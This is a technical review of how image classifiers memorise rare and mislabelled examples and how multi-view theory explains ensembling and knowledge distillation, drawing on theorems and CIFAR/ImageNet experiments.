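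Because two photographs are never exactly the same, fitting a rare example helps on new data only if it also changes the predictions on similar examples. Feldman calls this "coupling", shows that linear classifiers can have it in high dimensions, and expects that neural networks have it too. Allen-Zhu and Li's network doesn't have it. Cars that show only headlights form a natural group, but when the network fits one of them through the noise in that image, its predictions on the others don't improve. Whether fitting a rare example is useful therefore depends on how the network fits it.

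Memorising rare features may also help a model classify new combinations of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows that, in a linear setting, a model that has memorised rare features separately can classify combinations that never appeared in training.

### Measuring the benefit in image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained networks on random subsets containing 70% of the training set, using 2,000 subsets for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the others, because retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples. For every training example, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the rest. The difference between the two groups' results on a test example gave the training example's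 influence on that test example.

Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. These examples were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples.

They then looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test example by at least 15 percentage points.

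| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test examples in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Their share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples that appear in only one pair | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of these test examples depend strongly on only one training example, as Feldman's argument predicts. Removing the training examples in these pairs from CIFAR-100 (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of this loss came from the 888 test examples in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

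Some of the benefit arises because the datasets have closely related photographs in both the training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang found that training and test images linked by an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found 891 CIFAR-100 test images with duplicates in the training set, few of them exact. Their network misclassified 2.9% of these images, compared with 26.1% of the full test set. Accuracy on near-duplicates is weak evidence of how well the network handles new photographs of a rare kind. But more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, and most of the image pairs in that range look very similar without coming from the same series.

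These experiments also remove the rare examples entirely, rather than just preventing the network from fitting them. A removed example may contain a useful feature as well as accidental noise, and the network loses both. The results therefore show that rare examples are valuable, but they do not show that fitting the noise in those examples helps.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found a similar pattern in three language tasks, where removing the most memorised examples did more damage than removing random ones. But *SoK* (2023) points out that useless and mislabelled examples also have high memorisation values, and that only some memorised examples significantly affect the prediction on any test example.

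Feldman and Zhang also tested which part of the network does the memorising. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, then fixed every layer except the last and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 examples had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed layers had already been trained on every example and mapped the memorised ones close to others of their class. This is consistent with the patch models, in which the filters memorise and the output weights stay fixed.

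A more recent result is harder to reconcile with those models. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on images with random labels or random pixels. When the training set was larger, a network could memorise all of it after seeing each example fewer times. In the patch theorems, by contrast, different noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so memorising one example barely helps the network memorise the next.

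### Noise that differs between classes

Xu and Chen, in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bring the theory closer to these measurements by letting the noise carry information about the class. One patch holds the feature vector u_k of the example's class k, and the other holds the uneven noise described earlier, ξ = A_k ζ, where ζ has independent random entries with variance 1 and A_k is the matrix for class k. The noise averages to zero in every class, but A_k makes it stronger in some directions than in others, and these directions can differ between classes. For instance, handwritten sevens may vary mostly in slant and zeros mostly in width.

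Two noise patches from classes k and j have an inner product of typical size ‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A_kᵀA_j. If this size is larger within a class than between classes, the noise of a new example produces larger responses, positive or negative, in filters that have memorised noise from its own class. The ReLU removes the negative responses, and the positive ones raise the score of the correct class.

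The theorem uses two ratios. Write n_k for the number of training examples in class k, and compare this class with another class j:

- signal ratio = n_k²‖u_k‖⁴ / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²),
- noise correlation ratio = n_k‖A_kᵀA_k‖_F² / (n_j‖A_kᵀA_j‖_F²).

Gradient descent brings the training loss below any target, and the test error on class k depends on these ratios:

- If the signal ratio is large for every other class, the test error on class k is at most the sum of exp(−c_1 · signal ratio) over those classes.
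- If the noise correlation ratio is large for every other class, the error on the "long-tailed" examples of class k is at most the sum of exp(−c_2L² · noise correlation ratio).
- If both ratios are small, the test error on class k is at least a constant.

When all classes have the same noise and the same number of examples, the signal ratio gives Kou and colleagues' condition again, and the noise correlation ratio is 1. The correct class's filters then respond no more strongly to new noise than the other classes' filters do.

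For example, suppose classes j and k have the same number of examples, and the noise in each is equally strong in 10,000 directions, 2,000 of which they share. The noise correlation ratio is then 10,000/2,000 = 5. Adding examples to both classes in equal proportion raises the signal ratio but leaves the noise correlation ratio unchanged. If only class j becomes ten times larger, the noise correlation ratio for class k falls to 0.5, because the network memorises much more of class j's noise. Xu and Chen use this to explain an earlier observation that discarding examples from a majority group can reduce errors on a minority group. But the theorem only shows that the upper bound on class k's error rises, so the error itself may not.

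The term "long-tailed" also has a narrower meaning here than in Feldman's argument. An example counts as long-tailed if its noise produces a response at least of order L times the typical size in the trained filters of its own class. This depends on the trained network, whereas Feldman's groups are rare before any training. The theorem therefore proves that memorised noise helps with new examples that match it unusually well, but not that the network does well on rare groups in general.

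Xu and Chen's simulations used five classes, 1,000 dimensions, 100 filters per class and 100 training examples per class. At high noise correlation ratios, the network reached nearly optimal test accuracy even when the feature vectors had almost no length. As the theorem predicts, accuracy with features of length 10⁻⁶ stayed about the same when the number of examples per class rose from 10 to 200. To raise the ratio, Xu and Chen strengthened the noise of each class in a single direction. This direction is almost a hidden feature with a random sign, which makes the result less surprising. In the terms of the basic models, the network is partly learning features here as well as memorising.

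They also measured the noise of the MNIST digits and found large noise correlation ratios. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they scored each image by how much its removal changes the squared size of its class's covariance matrix, a score that requires no training. Scrawled digits and hard-to-classify objects scored high, and removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing low-scoring images. This agrees with the theorem, but unusual images may be useful for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't establish class-dependent noise as the cause.

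### The cost of limiting memorisation

Private training can test whether memorising rare examples helps, because it keeps them in the training set but makes them hard for the network to fit. It aims to stop others from working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The usual standard, differential privacy, requires that changing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

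This limits memorisation directly. Suppose that networks trained without an example get it right 10% of the time. With ε = 1, networks trained with it can get it right at most about 27% of the time. With ε = 8, the upper bound is almost 3,000 times the original 10%, so the guarantee doesn't usefully limit memorisation of this example.

At each training step, DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, shortens ("clips") any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n to the update. Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. In earlier results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

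Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed DP-SGD on Xu and Chen's data. In their bounds, clipping scales the updates for class k by

Λ_k = C / (‖u_k‖ + ‖A_k‖_F).

This slows the growth of a filter's response to each training example's noise, and the added noise disturbs the alignment further. The bound on the training loss no longer goes to zero, because it contains a residual that grows with σ_n, the scale of the added noise. For a fixed ε, σ_n must grow with the square root of the number of training steps.

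The bounds on test error contain a penalty for the noise that private training adds. For the signal, the penalty is nσ_n‖u_k‖√(2 log(2/δ)), where δ is the chance that the theorem's guarantee fails. For the memorised noise that helps with long-tailed examples, it is nσ_n√(d + L²)‖A_k‖_op, where ‖A_k‖_op is the strength of the noise in its strongest direction. If d = 10,000, δ = 0.01, L is small, and ‖u_k‖ and ‖A_k‖_op are both 1, the penalties are about 3.3nσ_n for the signal and 100nσ_n for the memorised noise. So if the two bounds are equal in ordinary training, private training worsens the one for long-tailed examples much more. With enough added noise, that bound also stops improving as L grows, that is, as examples match the memorised noise more closely. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they don't establish how much the actual errors differ.

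In experiments on synthetic data with ε = 8, Zhang and colleagues found that private training made the filters align far less with the training noise than with the signal, whereas ordinary training gave similar alignment with both. Private training still gave nearly optimal accuracy when the features were strong, but accuracy fell sharply when they were weak, even at high noise correlation ratios. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, but private networks did much worse on the atypical ones. Since the formal guarantee is so loose at ε = 8, the drop in accuracy must come from the practical effects of clipping and added noise.

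Memorising can instead hurt performance on new data when the noise carries no information about the label. In the basic two-patch model, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* finds that private training can do better on new data than ordinary gradient descent if the signal isn't too weak. Private training makes the network memorise less, and in this model the network loses nothing useful as a result.

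### Wrong labels

Memorising mislabelled examples, by contrast, can worsen the network's predictions on new data. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) studies the training of a two-patch ReLU network when a constant share of the labels is wrong and n·SNR² is of constant size. Under these conditions, unlike in Kou and colleagues' theorem, the signal is strong enough to affect how the network fits the training set.

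Let γ be the average response of a class's filters to the signal, and ρ their average response to the noise in one training example with that label. The example's margin, its score in favour of the recorded label, is about γ + ρ if the label is correct and ρ − γ if it is wrong. In the first stage of training, both quantities grow to a constant size, with γ slightly larger, so the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns all the mislabelled ones to their true class.

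Suppose this stage ends with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.8. The margins are 1.8 for a correct example and −0.2 for a mislabelled one, so one minus the probability of the recorded label is about 0.14 and 0.55 respectively. Each mislabelled example therefore has about four times as much influence on training as a correct one. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the effects on the signal nearly cancel, since 80 × 0.14 ≈ 11 and 20 × 0.55 = 11. But the growth of ρ on the mislabelled examples is not cancelled, so in the second stage ρ overtakes γ on a constant fraction of them, and the network fits their wrong labels through their noise. The signal coefficient may fall for a while, but it provably stays positive.

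In the paper, the test error at the end of the first stage of training is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′. This bound is tiny in high dimensions. Once the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' wrong-label rates. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the error is at least 5%. This supports stopping training early, for example when accuracy on held-out data is highest.

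The lower bound of 5% depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test example's noise patch is the sum of a noise patch from the training set and fresh noise. Some test examples therefore contain noise from a mislabelled training example, which the network associates with the wrong label. The reused patches stand for irrelevant details, such as backgrounds, that recur in new pictures. If all the noise were fresh, the memorised patches could be harmless, as in Kou and colleagues' favourable case.

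The two stages also appear in experiments. With 100 synthetic examples in 2,000 dimensions, each with a 10% chance of a wrong label, accuracy on the mislabelled examples fell to zero and then gradually rose. A VGG network trained on the CIFAR-10 classes "airplane" and "automobile", with a 20% chance of a wrong label, behaved similarly and eventually fitted all the wrong labels. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions first highlighted wings and car outlines, and later scattered patches of background.

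At the end of the first stage in this model, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2, so a threshold at log 2 separates them perfectly. This works because every example carries the signal at full strength. In multi-view data, a correctly labelled image of a car that shows only the headlights would also have a high loss early in training, so a rule that discards high-loss examples could discard it too.

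Feldman's argument gives a different reason for fitting labels that may be wrong. If an example is the only one from its group, its label is the best available evidence of the correct one. Not fitting it then raises the expected error by τ_1 times the difference between the probability that its label is right and that of the next most likely label. With two labels and a 90% chance that the recorded one is right, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the group has many other training examples, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and fitting a wrong label has no benefit and can do harm. This is true of every wrong label in the two-patch model, because all examples of a class share the same signal, so the two accounts don't contradict each other.

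A network that fits wrong labels can still keep much more information about the true classes in its inner layers than in its output. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels and then classified test images using the outputs of individual layers. They assigned each image to the class whose training examples produced outputs in the most similar directions, with classes still defined by the shuffled labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy from this method was more than twice the network's own test accuracy.

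Memorisation can do harm even when the labels are correct. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025), a network learns a simple but misleading pattern that fits most of the training set and memorises the exceptions. Its training loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn a more reliable pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li's headlight-only cars are exceptions of this kind.

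## Do trained image classifiers behave as the multi-view theory predicts?

In the multi-view theory, a network memorises cars that show headlights but no wheels because it happened to learn wheels first. Another network trained on the same data from a different random start may learn headlights first, so combining the two should correct some of each network's mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li proved three theorems about such combinations and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the results went in the predicted direction, but their sizes often differed from the predictions, and other papers explain some of the results without assuming multi-view data.

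### The predictions

In the theory, a single network has a test error of about π/2, where π is the share of single-view examples. The table shows what the three theorems predict for other ways of using the same architecture and training set. The last column uses π = 20%, as in the thought experiment.

| Procedure | Test error | With π = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One network | about 0.5π | 10% |
| Average of several networks (Theorem 2) | at most 0.001π | 0.02% |
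| One network trained to match that average (Theorem 3) | at most 0.001π | 0.02% |
| One network trained to match another single network (Theorem 4) | at most 0.26π | 5.2% |

For Theorem 2, we average the scores of several trained networks that differ only in their random start. If wheels and headlights are equally strong, each network has an even chance of missing headlights, so the probability that all L networks miss them is 1/2^L. The test error of the average is then about π/2^L, or just under 0.001π for ten networks.

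Averaging the networks' scores can classify a new headlight-only car correctly even if only one network has learned headlights. The others give every class a low score, because the noise they memorised in training doesn't recur, so the one network's high score for "car" decides the result.

### What a soft label adds

Theorem 3 concerns knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to match the output of another model, the teacher. This output is called a soft label and gives a probability for every class, such as 90% car and 10% cat, whereas an ordinary "hard" label gives only the class.

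These extra probabilities can make the student learn a feature it doesn't need for the hard labels. In the thought experiment, a car whose headlights look a little like cat eyes contains both car features with weight 1 and the cat-eye feature with weight 0.1. Together, the averaged networks have learned all the features, so their average scores for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that recognises cats only by their ears gives the picture a cat score of zero. It classifies the car correctly, but it can't match the soft label until it learns cat eyes.

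To put numbers on this, let the teacher's scores be 20 for car, 1 for cat and 0 for dog. Converted directly into probabilities, they give cat about six billionths, which is hardly different from a hard label. Distillation therefore first divides the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are:

| | Car | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (scores 20, 1, 0) | 77.8% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
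| Student without cat eyes (scores 20, 0, 0) | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

With the hard label, the student's probability for "car" is only about four billionths below 1, so this picture would hardly affect training any more. With the soft label, the student's probability for "cat" stays about one percentage point too low until the student learns the missing feature. The soft label also pulls the cat filters closer to the headlights, while the hard label would push them away.

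The theorem's version of distillation caps the scores and corrects the student's probabilities only where they are lower than the teacher's. The student also trains on the hard labels, but with much smaller steps. The student's test error is low for at least 90% of the training steps up to a time limit, but not necessarily at the last step.

### Why a single network can be a useful teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. This helps the student, which is surprising because the teacher is no more accurate than the student would be on its own. In Theorem 4, two networks F and G first train separately on the hard labels, and F then continues training to match G. F keeps its own features and also learns G's.

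F and G have each learned about k of the 2k features. They have learned the same feature for about half the classes and different features for the other half, so F ends up with about 1.5k features. F still lacks a quarter of the features, so its test error is about π/4. This calculation requires the two features of each class to be almost equally strong, which the theorem assumes. If F and G were the same network, F would already match the soft labels and learn nothing more.

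In practice, the student usually starts from new random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li tried both procedures and found almost the same accuracy.

### The tests on CIFAR

For each of six ResNet architectures, Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They also trained neural tangent kernel (NTK) models, whose features stay fixed. The table gives CIFAR-100 test accuracy for one NTK model and two of the ResNets. Both ResNets have 28 layers, and one is twice the standard width while the other is ten times the standard width.

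| | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10 | NTK model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.38% | 81.51% | 31.90% |
| Ten networks averaged | 81.13% | 84.69% | 38.32% |
| Several networks trained jointly | 73.18% | 81.83% | 41.47% |
| One network distilled from the average | 79.03% | 83.81% | 31.38% |
| One self-distilled network | 78.12% | 83.56% | 27.64% |

Joint training treats the average as one large network and trains all its parts together. Because memory was limited, Allen-Zhu and Li could combine only four of the wider ResNets this way, compared with ten of the other networks.

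Averaging ten ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 4.75 points, even though the individual networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. The networks were about equally good but made different mistakes. In the theory, this happens because each network misses a different set of about half the features.

The theory also explains why joint training doesn't bring the same gain. Once any part of the large network has learned wheels, no part receives much gradient for learning headlights. The theory doesn't explain why the jointly trained ResNet-28-2 networks did three points worse than a single one. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) attributes such drops in performance to networks that come to appear diverse during joint training without being so.

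For the NTK model, joint training was better than averaging, and distillation gave no gain. Ten NTK models, each with its own random features, have more features in total than one model, and joint training combines them better than averaging does. A student's features are fixed, so it can't acquire those of the other models. ResNets showed the opposite pattern, which is good evidence that averaging works differently for them.

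The sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that a distilled network will be as accurate as the average, but across the six ResNets on CIFAR-100, distillation achieved 40% to 84% of the gain from averaging. It also predicts that self-distillation will achieve half the gain of distillation from the average, but the measured share was 66% to 93%.

Most errors also remained after averaging. For ResNet-28-2, the test error fell from 23.6% to 18.9%, whereas the theory predicts almost no errors. The remaining errors must have causes that the data model leaves out, such as ambiguous pictures. A single network should get half of the single-view pictures wrong, so if the whole gain came from these pictures, they would make up about 9.5% of the test set.

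Allen-Zhu and Li then distilled the same average into ten students and averaged the students' outputs. The ResNet-28-2 students were 78.94% accurate individually and 80.35% accurate when averaged. This gain of 1.41 points compares with 4.75 for the original networks. The students were evidently more alike than the original networks, as we would expect if they had learned most of the same features. Under Theorem 3, the students would have learned all the features, so averaging them would not improve accuracy.

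We can't tell from the experiments how much of the variety among networks comes from the starting weights, because the seed also affects the order of the training examples. In the theorems, every step uses the whole training set, so only the starting weights can differ. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) says that varying both the starting weights and the example order is usually enough to make networks differ usefully.

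### Removing channels

Another experiment tested whether a picture still contains several usable features after the first layers of a network have processed it. Allen-Zhu and Li took a trained ResNet and fixed its first two blocks of layers. The output of these blocks consists of many parallel maps, called channels. They then trained new third blocks on all or part of this output. For a ResNet-28-4, which has 128 channels at this point, the accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

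| Input to each new network | One network | Eight networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 channels | 78.53% | 81.84% |
| 16 of the 128 channels | 74.93% | 81.74% |
| 16 channels, each the mean of eight | 75.17% | 79.14% |

A network that received only an eighth of the channels lost less than four points, so different channels must contain much of the same information about the class. Averaging eight such networks recovered almost all of the loss.

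But each of the eight networks received a different eighth of the channels, so together they had 128. In the last row, where each group of eight channels was merged into one, the average of eight networks was 2.7 points below the full-input average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a picture can be recognised in several ways, but weaker evidence that random starts lead networks to different features, because the networks also received different inputs.

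### Data without views

If averaging networks' outputs works because classes have several features, it shouldn't help on data without such features. As a control, Allen-Zhu and Li drew inputs from Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians and used small random networks to assign each input one of ten labels. They varied the type of labelling network, added wrong labels in some cases, and left a gap between the classes in others. They report that averaging ten networks raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points and often lowered it.

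This comparison is stricter than the one for ResNets because the baseline is the best of the ten networks rather than their mean. The accuracies on the Gaussian data had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point, and the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so averaging may have gained about a point over a typical network. That is well below the gain of 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-100. But Gaussian data also differ from photographs in many other ways, so the control doesn't show that multiple features cause the larger gain.

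All of these experiments compare accuracies over whole test sets. None tests whether a network fits a particular training example, such as a headlight-only car, through its noise. The networks could have reached the same accuracies by learning different features and fitting the remaining examples through rare features that also help classify similar pictures. The central claim about memorisation is therefore proved for the data model but not shown for these ResNets. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values can't distinguish fitting through noise from fitting through rare features either.

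### How many features does one network use?

In the theory, each class has two features, and each network uses only one of them to recognise the class. Allen-Zhu and Li made heatmaps of the image regions that ten ResNet-34 networks used to recognise cars, and the regions differed from network to network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*, made similar maps for a single ResNet-50. The network relied on a wheel in one picture and on a mirror, a front light or a door in others.

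They take this as confirmation that classes have several features, each enough to recognise the class. But all four maps come from the same network, so a single network had learned several features of cars. This conflicts with the two-feature model, but not with the version in which classes have many features and each network learns some of them.

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) presents an algorithm for counting the views behind a prediction. It searches a picture for separate regions that are each enough to preserve the prediction when everything else is masked. In one picture of a cat, it found six such regions for a ResNet-101, including an eye with part of the face, an ear, and the stripes on the body.

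The number of regions was closely related to accuracy. The ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of ImageNet pictures that had one region, 80.8% of those with two, and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Across networks, the average number of regions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. Better classifiers thus tend to have more ways of recognising the same picture, which agrees with the idea that learning more features reduces errors.

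But regions aren't the same as features. A left eye and a right eye count as two regions, although the theory would treat them as one feature on two patches. Pictures with many regions are also often typical examples of their class, which are easier to classify anyway.

### Do different starts lead to different features?

*Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks trained from different random starts share a core of features, while some rare features appear in only one network. These networks differ less than those in the two-feature model, where two networks learn different features for half the classes.

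In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested whether separate training runs yield more features than a single run. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, froze their weights, joined their last hidden layers and trained a linear classifier on the combined features. They did the same for a new task, iNaturalist 2018, which uses photographs from a different collection.

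| | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% |
| One ResNet-50 of four times the width | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% |

The last two rows have the same architecture and number of weights, so the difference in their results comes from training the parts separately. As in the CIFAR experiments, joint training gave almost no gain on the original task. The advantage of separate training was largest on the new task, where features that rarely mattered on ImageNet may matter more often.

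Zhang and Bottou's explanation is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's. They argue that training doesn't accumulate features that bring no further improvement on the training set. But they also suggest that training can remove redundant features after learning them, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's account the network never learns the second feature. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a slight penalty on large weights reached 94.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a linear classifier on its features reached only 29.17% on CIFAR-100. Without the penalty, the figures were 91.41% and 49.68%. Testing only the finished network can't show whether a missing feature was removed or never learned.

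*Merging of neural networks* (2022) combined two networks trained from different initialisations into one of the original size. The merged network was more accurate than either of them, and than a single network trained for as long as the whole procedure took. This fits the claim that one network can hold the features of both but doesn't learn them all in ordinary training.

Differences in training method or dataset create more variety among models than the random start does. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) joined the features of pairs of ImageNet models and found larger gains when the two models were trained with more dissimilar methods or datasets than when they differed only in their random start.

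Two recent papers tested networks that are not fully independent. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) found that averaging the outputs of networks trained from different starting weights gives higher test accuracy than averaging the outputs of networks whose weights lie between those of two trained networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) studied a method that saves computing resources by having the networks share most of their weights. On the MNIST digits, these networks had almost identical weights and outputs, and averaging their outputs gave about the same accuracy as a single network. Both results agree with the multi-view theory, but also with any other account in which averaging helps only when the networks make different mistakes.

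### Other explanations of averaging

A traditional explanation is that each network's output is the right answer plus random error, and that averaging reduces the error. Microsoft's account of the 2020 paper disputes this, partly because averaging 100 networks is typically no better than averaging ten. This argument is weak because, if the errors were independent, averaging ten networks would already remove 90% of their variance, and averaging 100 would only raise that to 99%. A better argument in the same account is that, if the average were just the right answer plus some remaining error, it isn't clear why training a network on it (distillation) should work better than training on the true labels.

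*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) studied how accuracy differs between networks trained with different seeds. On CIFAR-10, some pairs differed by more than a percentage point. The spread matched a simulation in which errors on different test images are independent, and the paper concluded that it is mostly chance variation from the limited size of the test set. This agrees with the theory's claim that networks with different seeds are about equally good.

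The assumption of independent errors nevertheless conflicts with the theory, which predicts that errors on pictures with the same single feature should occur together. A network that missed headlights should fail on most headlight-only cars, and one that learned them should get most of those cars right. Total accuracy is a poor test of this because a network that fails on headlight-only cars should succeed on wheel-only cars, so the number of errors would stay about the same whichever feature it learned. A more direct test would look for groups of pictures that each network gets either mostly right or mostly wrong.

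Averaging may also substitute for a larger network. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) considers models with fixed random features and more features than training examples. It proves that averaging infinitely many of them gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and that finite averages quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters.

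This theorem doesn't cover ResNets, which learn their features. But in the CIFAR-100 table, a single ResNet-28-10 reached 81.51% accuracy, slightly more than the 81.13% from averaging ten ResNet-28-2 networks. It is five times as wide as each of them and has about 25 times as many weights, so it is also larger than all ten combined. In the two-feature theory, extra width doesn't lead a network to learn more features, so the ResNet-28-10's improvement over a single ResNet-28-2 needs another explanation.

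### Repeated self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) challenged the theory's account of distillation most directly, in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. They distilled averages of two to nine networks into single students. Averaging more networks produced better students, as the theory predicts, but the average was always more accurate than its student, whereas Theorem 3 gives both the same bound. *Forget Me Not* (2025) likewise found that a student distilled from an average of independent networks is usually less accurate than the average.

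Pham and colleagues then repeated self-distillation, using each student as the teacher of the next. If every student learned its teacher's features and added some of its own, accuracy should keep rising. The table shows the mean of three runs on CIFAR-10, with a weight of 0.2 on the hard labels in the student's loss. "Augmented" means training used altered copies of the pictures.

| | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
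|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG-16 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| VGG-16, augmented | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

With other weights included, the first round of self-distillation raised accuracy in 11 of 12 settings, but only two settings improved in all three rounds. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

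The theory predicts shrinking gains, because each round should halve the share of missing features. For the first ResNet-18 in the table, a gain of 0.23 points in round 1 should be followed by gains of about 0.12 and 0.06, for a final accuracy of 95.97%. The observed accuracy was 95.62%, and the difference is larger than the variation between runs, so this result is evidence against a steady accumulation of features.

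It doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which covers only one round, and Allen-Zhu and Li had reported that further rounds add very little. One possible explanation is that students learn only part of what their teachers have learned, so they might lose some old features while gaining new ones. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) supports the first part of this explanation, finding that students often become more accurate while their predicted probabilities remain quite different from the teacher's.

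Another result in the same paper fits the multi-view theory better. Pham and colleagues found that averaging a network with its successive students was less accurate than averaging independently trained networks. The outputs of student and teacher also became more similar with each round. If students inherit features from their teachers, a chain of students should have less variety than independent networks.

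### Other explanations of distillation

Pham and colleagues suggest that self-distillation works by finding flatter minima, meaning trained weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. On CIFAR-10, the first student reached a flatter minimum than its teacher, but later students' minima were no flatter than the first student's, which would explain why the gains stop after one round.

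Some of their results don't fit this explanation. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% compared with 95.23%) but less flat by both of their measures. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, using a method designed to find flat minima, reached 96.25% accuracy. This was higher than any of the students, although the students were flatter.

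Self-distillation can also help a model that learns no features. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, studied a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights. The student trains on a mixture of the true values, with weight 1 − ξ, and the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ. They proved that the best choice of ξ gives the student strictly lower error than its teacher, unless a small change in the penalty would leave the teacher's error unchanged.

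With one input variable, self-distillation can correct a badly chosen penalty. The penalty multiplies the best-fitting slope by a factor below 1. Suppose a factor of 0.8 would predict best on new data. If the penalty is too weak and gives 0.9, training on the model's own predictions (ξ = 1) applies the factor again and gives 0.81, close to the ideal. If the penalty is too strong and gives 0.5, the best mixture has ξ = −1.2, which moves the student away from its teacher's predictions.

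This shows that a gain from self-distillation isn't by itself evidence for multi-view data. But it doesn't explain why, in the CIFAR experiments, self-distillation improved all the ResNets and generally failed to improve the NTK models. The theorem concerns squared error, not accuracy, and allows values of ξ that ordinary distillation doesn't use.

Self-distillation can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) tested this by retraining only the last layer of a ResNet on cat and dog images, some of them mislabelled. Self-distillation improved performance by about 5% with a moderate amount of data but barely helped when data were plentiful. Allen-Zhu and Li added no wrong labels to CIFAR, so this mechanism probably accounts for little of their gain.

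Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared the features of networks trained with and without distillation on CIFAR-100. They used 20 ordinary ResNet-18 networks, 20 ResNet-18 students and 20 larger ResNet-152 teachers. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer, and grouped features that behaved alike in different networks. The ordinary networks used about 71 features per picture, the students about 60 and the teachers about 59. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, compared with 96 for the ordinary networks.

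The lower number of features in students may be compatible with Theorem 3, even though distillation makes a network learn more features in that theorem. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation removes rare features specific to a few examples and leads the student to rely on a smaller set of reusable ones. But they counted a feature as used if any of the 20 networks of that type used it, so the number may be lower because the 20 students resembled one another more closely, as the multi-view theory predicts. The rare features that disappeared may also include memorised details, which a student would need less if it had learned more of the features that mark the classes. We would need the number of features in each network separately, and a way to tell a class's features from the noise in single pictures, to decide between these readings.

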